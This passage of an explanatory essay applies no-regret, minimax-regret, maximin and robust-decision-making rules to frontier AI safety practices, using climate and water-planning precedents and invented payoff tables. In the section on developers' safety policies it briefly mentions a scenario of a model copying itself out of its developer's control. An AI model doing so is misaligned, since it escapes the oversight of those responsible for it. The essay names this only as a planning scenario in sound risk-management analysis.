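# No-regret and low-regret tests for AI safety practices

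## What a no-regret measure is and why AI policy borrowed the idea

A no-regret measure is a precaution worth taking in every plausible future, including one where the danger it guards against never appears. American officials took up the phrase around 1990, when they had to set climate policy before scientists could say how severe global warming would be. Since 2025, writers on AI have applied the idea to frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) and to the lawmakers who must decide what to ask of them.

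A developer can choose from a handful of safety practices: testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, logging and reporting incidents, publishing a safety framework and reporting regularly to government, protecting employees who raise concerns, making its board responsible for overseeing risk, or delaying a release. Each practice takes staff time and money and causes delay, both in doing it and in proving that the company did it. Some also have side effects, such as leaked secrets or false reassurance. Hardly anyone has measured how well these practices work at AI companies, yet new models come out every few months.

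In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why the ordinary way to evaluate a safety practice fails for AI. That method involves multiplying the harm the practice might prevent by the probability of that harm, then comparing the result with the practice's downsides. A car insurer can estimate probabilities from past accidents, and a poker player can work them out from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so they offer personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. People also disagree about what a given policy would do, sometimes even about whether it would help or harm. For example, advocates of restricting powerful AI to a few actors consider this a safety measure,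 but Narayanan and Kapoor think it might make catastrophe more likely. Planners call this situation deep uncertainty, meaning that the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the possible futures or how actions lead to outcomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a joint essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, shows how much their expectations differ. The *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that for at least the next 50 years there would be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI.

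### The terms, with a shower head as the example

Under deep uncertainty, a planner can test each option against several scenarios instead of guessing which future is most likely. A scenario is one plausible course of events with no probability attached. The World Bank has recommended a similar approach for long-lived investment projects. NL4WorldBank's *1.2 Billion People at High Risk from Climate Change Worldwide* describes a method in which analysts test a project against scenarios ranging from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic. They do not predict a single revised rate of return, because that figure would depend too heavily on assumptions and encourage overconfidence.

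The planner also needs a baseline, which is what would happen without the measure, including whatever developers already do voluntarily. Let V(m, s) be the value of measure m in scenario s after all costs, and V(0, s) the value of the baseline in that scenario. The measure is no-regret if V(m, s) ≥ V(0, s) for every scenario considered. It is low-regret if it does slightly worse than the baseline in some scenarios and much better in others.

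Suppose a household buys a low-flow shower head for £30 and saves £40 a year on water and heating. The purchase is no-regret because it pays for itself within a year whether or not the region's droughts get worse. A £500 flood guard for the front door is low-regret because the household loses £500 if the river never rises but may save £20,000 of floors and furniture if it does. These verdicts can easily change. If the water company was about to hand out free shower heads, the £30 bought nothing the household wouldn't have had anyway. If the spray is so weak that people shower for twice as long, the savings disappear.

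Climate bodies differ in how strictly they define no-regret measures. The World Bank's strict definition, which IUCN's *Ecosystem based Adaptation* (2014) quotes, covers options "justified under all plausible future scenarios, including the absence of manmade climate change". *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*, Martin's survey for ClimateXChange, Scotland's centre of expertise on climate change, gives other definitions. The City of London Corporation required benefits to exceed costs however much the climate changes, and used "low-regret" for low-cost measures with potentially large benefits if it does change. Britain's Adaptation Sub-Committee used one definition for both no-regret and low-regret measures. They had to be cost-effective today and either bring other benefits or avoid hard trade-offs with other policy goals, but their benefits needed only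 to be "less sensitive" to precise climate projections, a weaker requirement than the World Bank's. A working definition that IUCN shared with two UN agencies doesn't mention cost and includes community measures that merely avoid making people more vulnerable.

In practice, the label became even looser. The City's plan, as Martin reproduces it, lists a requirement for rainwater harvesting in buildings as "no-regret" in one place and "low-regret" in another. It also labels an instruction to "do everything possible" about high temperatures on the Underground as no-regret. That cannot be right, because a measure with no limit on its cost could fail in any scenario.

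### From climate policy to AI policy

The reasoning reached American climate policy in the first days of George H. W. Bush's presidency. On 30 January 1989 his Secretary of State, James Baker, told the newly formed Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that governments probably could not wait for certainty, and that their first steps should make sense on their own merits. Energy efficiency, the standard example in the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*, would cut carbon dioxide emissions and also reduce dependence on foreign oil. A climate-history blog post, All Our Yesterdays' *January 30, 1989*, applies the phrase "no regrets" to this speech, though the newspaper did not use it. Two years later, *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991) set out the administration's international proposals under that name.

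*Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a 1995 retrospective by two US Environmental Protection Agency officials, Hecht and Tirpak, lists "no regrets" among the main principles that the United States took into the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention. It meant programmes "useful in their own right", and Hecht and Tirpak attribute its adoption to scientific uncertainty. In the same negotiations the United States refused any binding targets and timetables for emissions, largely because of the projected economic cost. Governments could therefore use the phrase to justify taking some action and, if they wished, to justify stopping there. Bert Bolin, the panel's chairman, had already raised this problem on the day of Baker's speech, when he told the Los Angeles Times that efficiency was critically important but would not be enough by itself. Each measure on a no-regret list can be worth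 taking even if all of them together fall well short of what the danger requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase for AI in much the same sense. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Because they might be wrong, they want policymakers to prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them fail. They favour resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working, and sort the proposals for it into four groups:

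1. Protection for the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and equitable labour markets.
2. Groundwork for technical defences and good policy: research funding, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and AI literacy.
3. Direct interventions that help in any future, including early warning systems, defences against known risks, legal protection for researchers, adverse event reporting and whistleblower protection.
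4. Measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as open model releases and greater competition.

The paper calls every measure outside the last group "no regret". Open releases do not qualify because the paper identifies a scenario in which they do damage, which is how the test should work. The paper still supports pursuing the measures in the last group, but cautiously and with readiness to reverse course. On a strict reading, it shows that the benefits of the no-regret measures are robust but leaves their costs unsettled. A measure can help in every scenario and still cost more than it is worth in some of them, and protecting a country's press and labour markets could be very expensive.

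### Winter and Bullock's version

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) start from a different picture of the future, based on four assumptions. First, there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Second, nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. Third, a technology with so much military importance will eventually need some government oversight. Fourth, governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

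From this they conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on being ready to regulate well. The measures they recommend are:

- public transparency requirements and confidential reports to government, with independent audits to follow
- whistleblower protection
- secure sharing of information within and between governments
- rules and definitions that an agency can update quickly
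- government evaluation of models, and support for independent evaluators
- better security for model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
- faster and better-paid government hiring
- no sweeping federal override of state AI laws before a federal framework exists

They say that these would place "only negligible burdens" on AI companies, and that taxpayers would bear the cost instead.

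Winter and Bullock call their proposals "win-win" and do not use the term "no-regret". They concede that the measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress levels off. Taxpayers would then have paid for expertise they did not need, perhaps a great deal of it, since Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit. They defend the spending by its expected value, arguing that even with a 95% chance that the money is wasted, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify it. That argument depends on both the probability and a very large benefit. It might support calling the measures low-regret if they cost little, but it cannot show that they are no-regret, and a reader who puts the chance of transformative AI at nearly zero has no reason to accept it. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the case, extends the period to "15 years or so"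 and says that he will not try to persuade people who are certain such systems are hype.

The proposals could also do harm. Libertarian critics worry that a government with more capacity to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock leave expanded emergency powers off their list because they think the US government appears to have abused such powers in its dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over a defence contract. They judge that reporting rules and evaluations are much harder to abuse, which seems right, but they admit they cannot promise it. Whether their list passes a no-regret test depends partly on whether the scenarios tested include an overbearing government.

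### Where the lists agree

The same practices recur despite the different starting points. The joint essay in Asterisk is a useful third comparison because its authors disagree more sharply about the future than the other two essays' authors do.

| Practice | Narayanan and Kapoor | Winter and Bullock | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Not listed | Government and independent evaluations | Independent audits during and after training |
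| Incident reporting | Adverse event reporting | Incident reports to government | Fast public disclosure of safety incidents |
| Published frameworks and reports | Transparency requirements | Public frameworks, confidential reports | Public safety measures and detailed safety reports |
| Whistleblower protection | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Board oversight | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
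| Pauses and delayed releases | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

None of the lists includes board oversight. The closest mention is Winter and Bullock's remark that attempts to make companies put the public ahead of shareholders through clever governance structures have "failed spectacularly". That tells us little about an ordinary board committee that reviews risk, which is a less ambitious measure. The lists also omit pauses. Winter and Bullock reject a treaty banning frontier development, though they note that a developer with well-protected weights can hold back a dangerous model, but loses that option once someone steals the weights.

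The authors disagree about testing more than the table suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can reliably establish AI's risks before deployment, which is one reason they prefer resilience. By 2026 their position had softened a little. In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that voluntary evaluations before release would be a fairly mild intervention and, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

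The agreement among the three lists is decent evidence that the benefits of transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection do not depend on one forecast. It is weaker evidence than three separate endorsements would be, because Narayanan and Kapoor helped to write two of the lists. The headings are also so broad that people could agree on them and still disagree about the details. "Transparency", for example, might mean a short public policy or a long technical report on every model.

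The camps also disagree less than they did about AI's capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Their policy advice has barely changed. They want a broad portfolio of defences and call resilience the most neglected part.

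### The missing costs

None of these authors has measured what the practices cost. Winter and Bullock come closest when they discuss a federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They say the whole burden would have been about five companies each sending one email every few months. But preparing the contents would take more work than sending the email. The rule would have required companies to report the results of internal safety evaluations and explain how they protect their model weights, and they would have to produce that material, check it and get their lawyers to approve it. If a company does most of this work anyway, the extra cost is small. The same is true of the transparency laws in California and New York, which Winter and Bullock describe as making companies publish documents much like those they already published voluntarily.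 The extra benefit is smaller too, at least for as long as the companies would have continued without a law.

Kapoor and Narayanan go further in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, saying that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". That is hard to reconcile with their own list of resilience measures, which includes transparency requirements and adverse event reporting. Winter and Bullock are more candid about the drawbacks of particular measures. They grant that audits are more burdensome than reports, that public disclosure can expose trade secrets, and that whistleblower laws may bring some frivolous lawsuits and, if drafted too broadly, help employees take confidential material. They think careful drafting can manage all of these problems, but they don't quantify any of them.

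## The decision rules, with a worked comparison

Suppose a developer about to release a new model has four options. It can change nothing, keep a log of incidents, test the model for dangerous abilities before release, or pause for a long time. The table gives each option an invented value, in millions of dollars, in three futures. The model does trivial harm in the benign future, serious but familiar harm in the troubled one, and enormous harm in the catastrophic one.

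| Option | Benign | Troubled | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | −5 | −100 | −6,000 |
| Incident log | −4 | −71 | −5,801 |
| Testing | −20 | −40 | −4,520 |
| Long pause | −1,000 | −1,000 | −2,000 |

Each figure is the cost of the practice plus the harm that remains, regardless of who bears them. If the developer does nothing new, the harm is 5, 100 or 6,000. The log costs 1 and prevents 2, 30 or 200 of that harm. Testing costs 20 and prevents 5, 80 or 1,500. The pause costs 1,000 and prevents 5, 100 or 5,000. Some people fear AI disasters far worse than a $6 billion loss, but the smaller figure keeps the arithmetic readable.

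With the top row as the baseline, only the log passes the no-regret test, V(m, s) ≥ V(0, s) in every scenario. It does better than the baseline by 1, 29 and 199. Testing fails because it does 15 worse in the benign future, and the pause fails because it does worse in both the benign and the troubled futures. The log passes narrowly. If a side effect lowered its value by 2 in every future, say because staff waste time on trivial reports, its value in the benign future would drop to −6, which is 1 below the baseline. It would then be low-regret instead, still gaining 27 and 197 in the other two futures.

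Testing still looks sensible. If we leave out the catastrophic future and let p be the chance of the troubled one, testing gains 60 in the troubled future and loses 15 in the benign one, so it breaks even when 60p = 15(1 − p), or p = 20%. If the only possible futures are the benign and catastrophic ones, testing gains 1,480 in the catastrophe and breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is about 1%. Anyone who recommends testing on these figures therefore has to make some claim about probability, but a weak one is enough.

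### Regret and the two meanings of "low-regret"

The no-regret test compares each measure with the baseline and never with the other measures. A measure can therefore pass and still be a poor choice. To see how poor, we need the idea of regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage made precise in the early 1950s. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first came out in 1954, called the quantity "loss" because he thought the word "regret" was "charged with emotion". It is the gap, in a given scenario, between the chosen option and the best one available:

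R(m, s) = V*(s) − V(m, s), where V*(s) is the highest value that any available option reaches in scenario s.

The minimax regret rule is to find each option's largest regret across the scenarios and choose the option for which that figure is smallest. The best values in the three columns above are −4, −40 and −2,000, which gives these regrets:

| Option | Benign | Troubled | Catastrophic | Largest regret |
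|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 | 60 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Incident log | 0 | 31 | 3,801 | 3,801 |
| Testing | 16 | 0 | 2,520 | 2,520 |
| Long pause | 996 | 960 | 0 | 996 |

The log is a no-regret measure, yet its largest regret is 3,801, almost as bad as that of doing nothing. Both are true because "no-regret" means only that nobody will wish the company had skipped the log. In the catastrophic future, everybody would still wish the company had done more.

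"Low-regret" has a similar ambiguity. So far it has meant a small possible loss against the baseline. Energy planners also use Savage's concept of regret, under which a low-regret option is one whose largest regret is small; *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025) cites his original paper. The two meanings can rank options in opposite orders. Testing can lose at most 15 against the baseline and the pause can lose 995, but testing's largest regret is 2,520 and the pause's is the smallest in the table. When a policy paper uses the phrase, it helps to check which meaning is intended.

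Savage did not think minimax regret should always be followed. He found it acceptable mainly when the recommended option's largest regret is quite small compared with what other serious options put at risk. The pause meets that condition poorly, since its largest regret, 996, is about 40% of testing's. By 1971, in the preface to the revised edition, he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day.

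His version of the rule also allowed a decision-maker to choose at random. If the company paused with a probability of about 72% and otherwise tested, its largest expected regret would fall to about 717. Few boards would decide on a release at random, so the comparisons here leave out random choices.

### Maximin

Savage was adapting a rule by another statistician, Abraham Wald, that used outcomes instead of regrets. Under Wald's rule, maximin, the decision-maker finds the worst value of each option across the scenarios and chooses the option whose worst value is highest. In symbols, this is the m that maximizes min V(m, s), where the minimum is over the scenarios s. The worst values in the table are −6,000, −5,801, −4,520 and −2,000, so the company pauses.

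Both rules recommend the pause here, but they switch to testing at different costs. Minimax regret switches once the pause costs more than 1,762, because the regret of pausing unnecessarily then exceeds the greatest regret of testing. Maximin switches only once the pause costs more than 3,520. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of the models economists use for climate policy, similarly concludes that maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret less so.

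Savage made a sharper complaint. Suppose a man suspects that his ladder is defective. A new one costs him 1 unit whatever the truth is. Using the old one brings him a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth 10 if it is not. Under maximin he buys the new ladder, reasonably enough. But suppose he can first inspect the old one for free, and the inspection is wrong one time in a hundred (an error rate added here for the arithmetic). If he trusts the inspection, his expected result is −1.09 when the ladder is defective and +0.98 when it is sound. Since −1.09 is slightly worse than −1, under maximin he still throws the old ladder away, and no imperfect inspection could change that. Under minimax regret he trusts the inspection, because his largest regret is then 0.09, against 2 for throwing away a sound ladder. This matters for AI because much of the reason to test a model is to act differently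 on good and bad results, and a company that followed maximin strictly might have no use for a reassuring test.

Every value in the catastrophic column is lower than every value in the other columns, so maximin depends on that column alone. Puppe and Schlag (2007) started from the axioms that the mathematician John Milnor used to characterise maximin in the 1950s, and showed that these still single out the rule as long as the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a rule that ignores the bad states also satisfies the axioms. They found a similar dependence on overlap for minimax regret. Without the catastrophic column, both rules recommend testing. The choice between testing and a pause therefore depends on whether to count the catastrophe, which the axioms do not settle.

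### Robust decision making

Both rules pick out one option from a fixed list and a handful of scenarios. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the American research organisation RAND, uses a computer to examine a great many futures and treats the list of options as a draft. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". The analysis goes in a loop:

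1. The people with a stake in the decision agree on what they want to achieve, which options they have, what they are uncertain about, and a model that links these together. They do not have to agree on probabilities.
2. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and record how it does.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which an option fails. A water plan might fail only when demand grows fast and rainfall drops by more than a tenth.
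4. Everyone looks at the trade-offs. They may ask how likely the failure conditions would have to be before a different option became preferable.
5. The analysts revise the options to repair the weaknesses, often by adding a signal to watch for and an action to take when it appears. Then they run the tests again.

Analysts often judge the results by satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough in as many futures as possible. For a threshold t, an option's score is the share of futures in which V(m, s) ≥ t. Analysts can also set a ceiling on regret and count the futures in which R(m, s) stays below it. In the table, if "good enough" means losing no more than $50 million, testing succeeds in two of the three futures, the log and the baseline in one each, and the pause in none. If it means losing no more than $2.5 billion, the pause succeeds in all three and each of the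 other options in two. Because the threshold can change which option ranks first, analysts need to justify their choice of threshold.

In an early application, RAND analysts compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. They ran four strategies (neither, taxes only, subsidies only, and both) through 1,611 simulated futures. All the simulations matched economic history from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Taxes alone did best where clean technology spread easily and climate damage was small, and the combination did best elsewhere. The combination was only slightly worse than taxes alone in the first group of futures, while taxes alone were considerably worse in the rest. This comparison is more useful than a ranking because it lets someone who expects small damages see exactly what is in dispute.

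We can try the loop's last step on the AI example by having the developer test the model and pause only if the tests reveal the catastrophic danger. Suppose the tests catch it seven times in ten and never raise a false alarm. This option is worth −20, −40 and, on average, −2,770. Its largest regret is 770, lower than the unconditional pause's 996. If the tests catch the danger only half the time, the largest regret rises to 1,270 and the unconditional pause is better again. The argument is now about the reliability of the tests, which people can at least investigate, rather than the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows.

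### How a new option can change the ranking of the old ones

One defect of minimax regret is that adding an option can reverse the order of two others, even if their values stay the same and the new option isn't chosen. Suppose option A is worth 10 in one future and 0 in another, while option B is worth 4 and 5. The best values are 10 and 5, so A's regrets are 0 and 5 and B's are 6 and 0. The rule recommends A because its largest regret is smaller. Now add option C, worth 0 in the first future and 8 in the second. The best value in the second future rises to 8, so A's largest regret becomes 8, while B's stays at 6 and C's is 10. The rule now recommends B.

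Economists call this menu dependence. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016), a study of the use of minimax regret in energy planning, notes that the rule is "much used in practice" despite this flaw, and that neither the ordinary minimax rule nor an analysis with probabilities shares it. Savage credited the objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrated it with a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have a duck instead of a chicken. Savage accepted that this is absurd if the rule is supposed to identify the best option, but he defended the rule as only a rule of thumb for cases in which nobody can say what is best.

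He also thought that the behaviour makes more sense for a group. A committee whose members want the same things but disagree about the probabilities could choose the option for which the most aggrieved member gives up least, by that member's own estimates. A banquet committee about to order chicken might well switch to duck on learning that goose is available, because the goose enthusiasts now have more to give up. Disputes over AI look rather like this, since people who mostly agree that both disasters and wasted effort are bad disagree about which is more likely.

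Because regret depends on which options are listed, whoever draws up the list can influence the result. With the pause on the list, testing has a largest regret of 2,520. If the pause is removed as politically impossible, the best value in the catastrophic future becomes testing's own −4,520, and testing's largest regret drops to 16, against 1,281 for the log and 1,480 for doing nothing. Testing then easily meets Savage's condition for trusting the rule, which the pause met poorly. The passage of time can raise the same problem. Halpern and Leung's *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) points out that in a series of decisions it is unclear whether options already passed up should stay on the list. A company that could have paused last year but no longer can will judge its remaining options differently depending on whether the pause still counts.

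The no-regret test avoids this problem because it needs only the measure and the baseline. However, changing the baseline can still reverse the result, as with the free shower heads.

### Who chooses the scenarios?

Critics say that all of these rules only give back what the analyst put in, and the table supports them. Removing the catastrophic future changes the minimax-regret choice from the pause to testing. Removing the benign future instead lets testing pass the no-regret test. Adding scenarios can never help a measure pass that test, so an opponent can make any measure fail by imagining a scenario in which it backfires, such as thieves stealing the incident log and learning from it how to cause the next incident. The results therefore depend almost entirely on which scenarios the analyst counts as plausible.

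Climate economists have already had this argument. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad applied minimax regret to a choice among six leading climate models. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) objects that there is no good reason to think any of the six is correct, because many other models exist, each with its own forecast. It proposes giving each scenario a degree of membership in the set and adding a residual state for whatever the named scenarios omit. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) calls the evidence for minimax regret weak and objects that the rule does not distinguish likely scenarios from unlikely ones, so a far-fetched future can determine the choice.

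One reply is to make the choice of scenarios harder to rig. The RAND analysts ended their tax study by using an algorithm to search for futures that would overturn their conclusion, and it found none. A panel that includes people with very different expectations can do something similar by hand, with each member contributing a future they take seriously. Scenarios can also cover disagreements about values. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) varied both the climate model and the discount rate, which sets how much weight people today give to future costs. The analysis pointed to a fairly low discount rate of 2% a year.

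These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. A search algorithm can explore only the futures that its model can represent, and no simulation of AI's effects on society has a track record close to that of a climate model. An expected-value calculation has the same problem, because it gives zero probability to any future that nobody thought of. A list of scenarios is at least short enough for a critic to read and point out what is missing.

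### Is minimax regret too cautious?

An ambiguity-averse person prefers known odds to unknown ones. Minimax regret is an extreme form of this preference, because an option's largest regret across the scenarios equals its largest expected regret across all possible probabilities, including a 100% chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks the catastrophe in the table has a one in a thousand chance of happening will find it strange to spend $1 billion on a pause because the chance might be 100%. On expected value, the pause beats testing only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 28%.

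Savage claimed that regret avoids the "ultrapessimism" he saw in maximin, and the ladder shows how it can. Parmigiani disputed this as a general claim in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (1992), giving an example where minimax regret is ultrapessimistic in Savage's own sense but the ordinary minimax rule is not.

Some defenders answer that a milder rule often gives the same recommendation. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 climate-economy models, worked out the best policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximises expected welfare, treating all the models as equally likely, takes nearly thirty years longer. When they minimised average regret instead of maximum regret,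 the chosen policy still reached net zero in 2050, so they concluded that their finding does not depend much on focusing on the worst case.

This support is weaker than it seems, because if the models have equal weight and regret is in the same units as welfare, the option with the lowest average regret also has the highest average welfare. The thirty-year gap must then come from something else, perhaps the way the study measured regret or its restriction to 100 candidate policies. The study also found, more helpfully, that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much produced roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little. Minimax regret leads to caution when doing too little causes more regret than doing too much. If overreaction caused more regret, the rule would favour doing less.

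A better answer to the objection is to use probabilities, but only as a range. Suppose everyone accepts that the chance of catastrophe lies between 0.1% and 10%. The company can then choose the option whose largest expected regret within that range is smallest. That figure is about 266 for testing, 408 for the log, 454 for doing nothing and 995 for the pause, so the company tests. Testing would remain the choice until the upper end of the range reached about 39%. This method no longer avoids probabilities altogether, but it lets people who disagree widely about the odds agree on what to do.

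### The maximin argument for regulating AI

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argued that when a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should follow maximin and choose the policy with the best worst case. He was answering an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, which held that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson agreed that nobody can quantify the risk precisely. But he said that most AI experts in a recent survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, and that governments have acted on risks they could only estimate in climate policy, pandemics and genetic modification. He concluded that meaningfully reducing the risk through regulation is better than waiting for firmer numbers.

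The argument works well against the view that uncertainty is itself a reason to do nothing, but it applies maximin only loosely. The word "nontrivial" makes probability matter, whereas strict maximin gives a one-in-a-billion catastrophe the same weight as a likely one. Tokson also grants that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers think the lost benefits of innovation probably outweigh the harms of AI, which is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning with rough numbers. He supported California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers. Strict maximin would instead select the most drastic measure that improves the worst case, as it selects the pause in the table.

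Opponents reply that restriction has worst cases too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the two possible errors for a proposed treaty to halt frontier development. Wrongly continuing results in human extinction, while countries that wrongly halt may forgo economic, medical, scientific and military benefits and fall behind nations that ignore the treaty. Extinction is still the worst of these outcomes, so maximin still favours the treaty. The opponents' reply works only if restriction itself could lead to something comparably bad. Narayanan and Kapoor raise such a possibility when they worry that concentrating AI in a few hands would make catastrophe more likely.

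Such a future can be added to the table as a column in which a less careful rival takes the lead during the pause, so that the pause ends at −9,000 and every other option at −5,000. The pause now has the worst outcome, so maximin selects testing. Minimax regret does too, because the pause's largest regret has risen to 4,000. Adding one column has reversed the recommendations of both rules. People who disagree about regulation can therefore both appeal to maximin, while actually disagreeing about whether that column belongs in the table. To settle that, they have to judge how likely such a rival is, and maximin was supposed to make this kind of judgement unnecessary.

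### Robust decision making and developers' safety policies

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the suitability of robust decision making and similar techniques for frontier AI "largely untested". It also considers conventional cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, although some developers' frameworks refer to weighing risks against benefits.

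Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies robust decision making to the policies in which developers say what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These policies already have adaptive triggers, which require a company to add safeguards or hold a model back if it crosses a capability threshold. Mengesha criticizes the policies for assuming that prevention will work and for keeping each company's triggers internal. They have no explicit plan for events such as a model copying itself out of the company's control but failing to improve itself, or a cyberattack disabling biosafety systems in laboratories. In an emergency, companies and governments would be learning for the first time how the others reason.

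He proposes a Scenario Response Registry as a remedy. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, which an independent panel would choose. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans and look for gaps. Organizations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

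Like robust decision making, this approach looks for plans that hold up across many futures. But the filings would be if-then statements, with no simulation to estimate how much each plan was worth in each future. Current knowledge may not allow more than that. As a result, the registry would be far more useful for finding missing plans than for judging whether a plan was worth the resources it required.

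Mengesha is frank about that cost. Companies would have to map scenarios and find reliable warning signs before seeing any benefit. Badly set triggers can cause false alarms, which erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, or miss real problems and let harm build up. The indicators also need constant upkeep, or monitoring is reduced to occasional check-ins. The benefits of resilience spread across society, while the costs fall on those who slow down, narrow a release or pay for standby capacity, so a practice can be no-regret for society and still lose money for the company that adopts it.

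### The costs to count

The verdict on the incident log turned on $2 million. A practice can easily pass a no-regret test because somebody left out a cost, so an assessment has to look for at least these five, and count only what the practice adds to the baseline:

- Staff time. This includes the hours spent on the practice itself and the hours spent proving to a regulator, auditor or board that the company did it. The second part can be the larger one when the company would have done the work anyway.
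- Delay. A later release postpones revenue, and it also postpones whatever good the model does for its users. If a day's delay costs $2 million, ten days would double the cost of testing in the table and raise its break-even chance against the troubled future from 20% to about 47%. Tests that run alongside other work may cause no delay at all.
- Diverted safety work. The people who write reports and run evaluations could often be doing other safety research. The cost is the value of that research, which may be well above their salaries and is probably highest in the futures where the danger is real. Two practices that each pass alone can fail together if they need the same few specialists.
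- Side effects. A clean test result may reassure people falsely, staff may learn to satisfy a metric, a report may leak secrets, and a test may itself cause harm. These costs are the hardest to put in figures and the easiest to omit.
- Difficulty of reversal. If the benign future arrives, a company can drop a voluntary practice within weeks, while a legislature may take years to repeal a law. A pause can end on paper in a day, but the researchers who left during it may not come back. The longer a practice outlives its usefulness, the more its costs in the benign future add up.

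## Water supply planning and home insulation as tests of the idea

Climate planners have used the no-regret idea long enough for researchers to compare some of its predicted benefits with the results. Water planners in England and Wales used it to separate work they could start at once from work that could wait. Governments paid for home insulation partly because engineers calculated that it would pay for itself, and economists later checked this against energy bills.

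### Sorting the options for water supply

Water companies in England and Wales have to plan their supplies decades ahead. Traditionally, they made one best estimate of future supply and demand, added a safety margin, and found the cheapest way to close any gap. Climate change undermines this method because climate models project different amounts of rain. Hallegatte's *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) warns that designers cannot simply use the output of one climate model, and that better information probably won't arrive soon. It suggests five ways to cope: no-regret measures, flexible or reversible options, safety margins in new investments, "soft" measures such as long-term planning, and shorter planning horizons.

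Wilby and Dessai (2010), in *Robust adaptation to climate change*, start from the options instead of a climate forecast. Planners first keep the options that would help with present needs, such as getting through the droughts a region already has. Nobody needs to believe a climate model to see the benefit of these options. Planners then test them against many climate futures and keep those that still work acceptably, which removes options that suit today's climate but would fail in a different one.

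Planners can run a simple version of the second screen by changing one assumption at a time. *Assessing the robustness of adaptation decisions to climate change* tested the 25-year plan of Anglian Water, a company in the East of England, in this way, varying greenhouse gas emissions, the climate's sensitivity to those emissions, and the choice of climate model. This method identifies the uncertainties that could change the decision, but it can miss failures that happen only when two assumptions are wrong at the same time.

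Leakage reduction tends to pass both screens. A company pays to treat and pump water that then seeps into the ground, so a repair saves money in a wet future as well as a dry one. The company can also make repairs a few at a time and stop when they are no longer worthwhile. A reservoir, by contrast, is one large investment that may go unused for decades. The invented figures below, in millions of pounds, compare each option with doing nothing.

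| Option | Wet future | Middling future | Dry future |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of leak repairs | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| Second round of leak repairs | −35 | −25 | 5 |
| Reservoir now | −300 | −100 | 600 |
| Reservoir later, if the climate turns dry | 0 | 0 | 450 |

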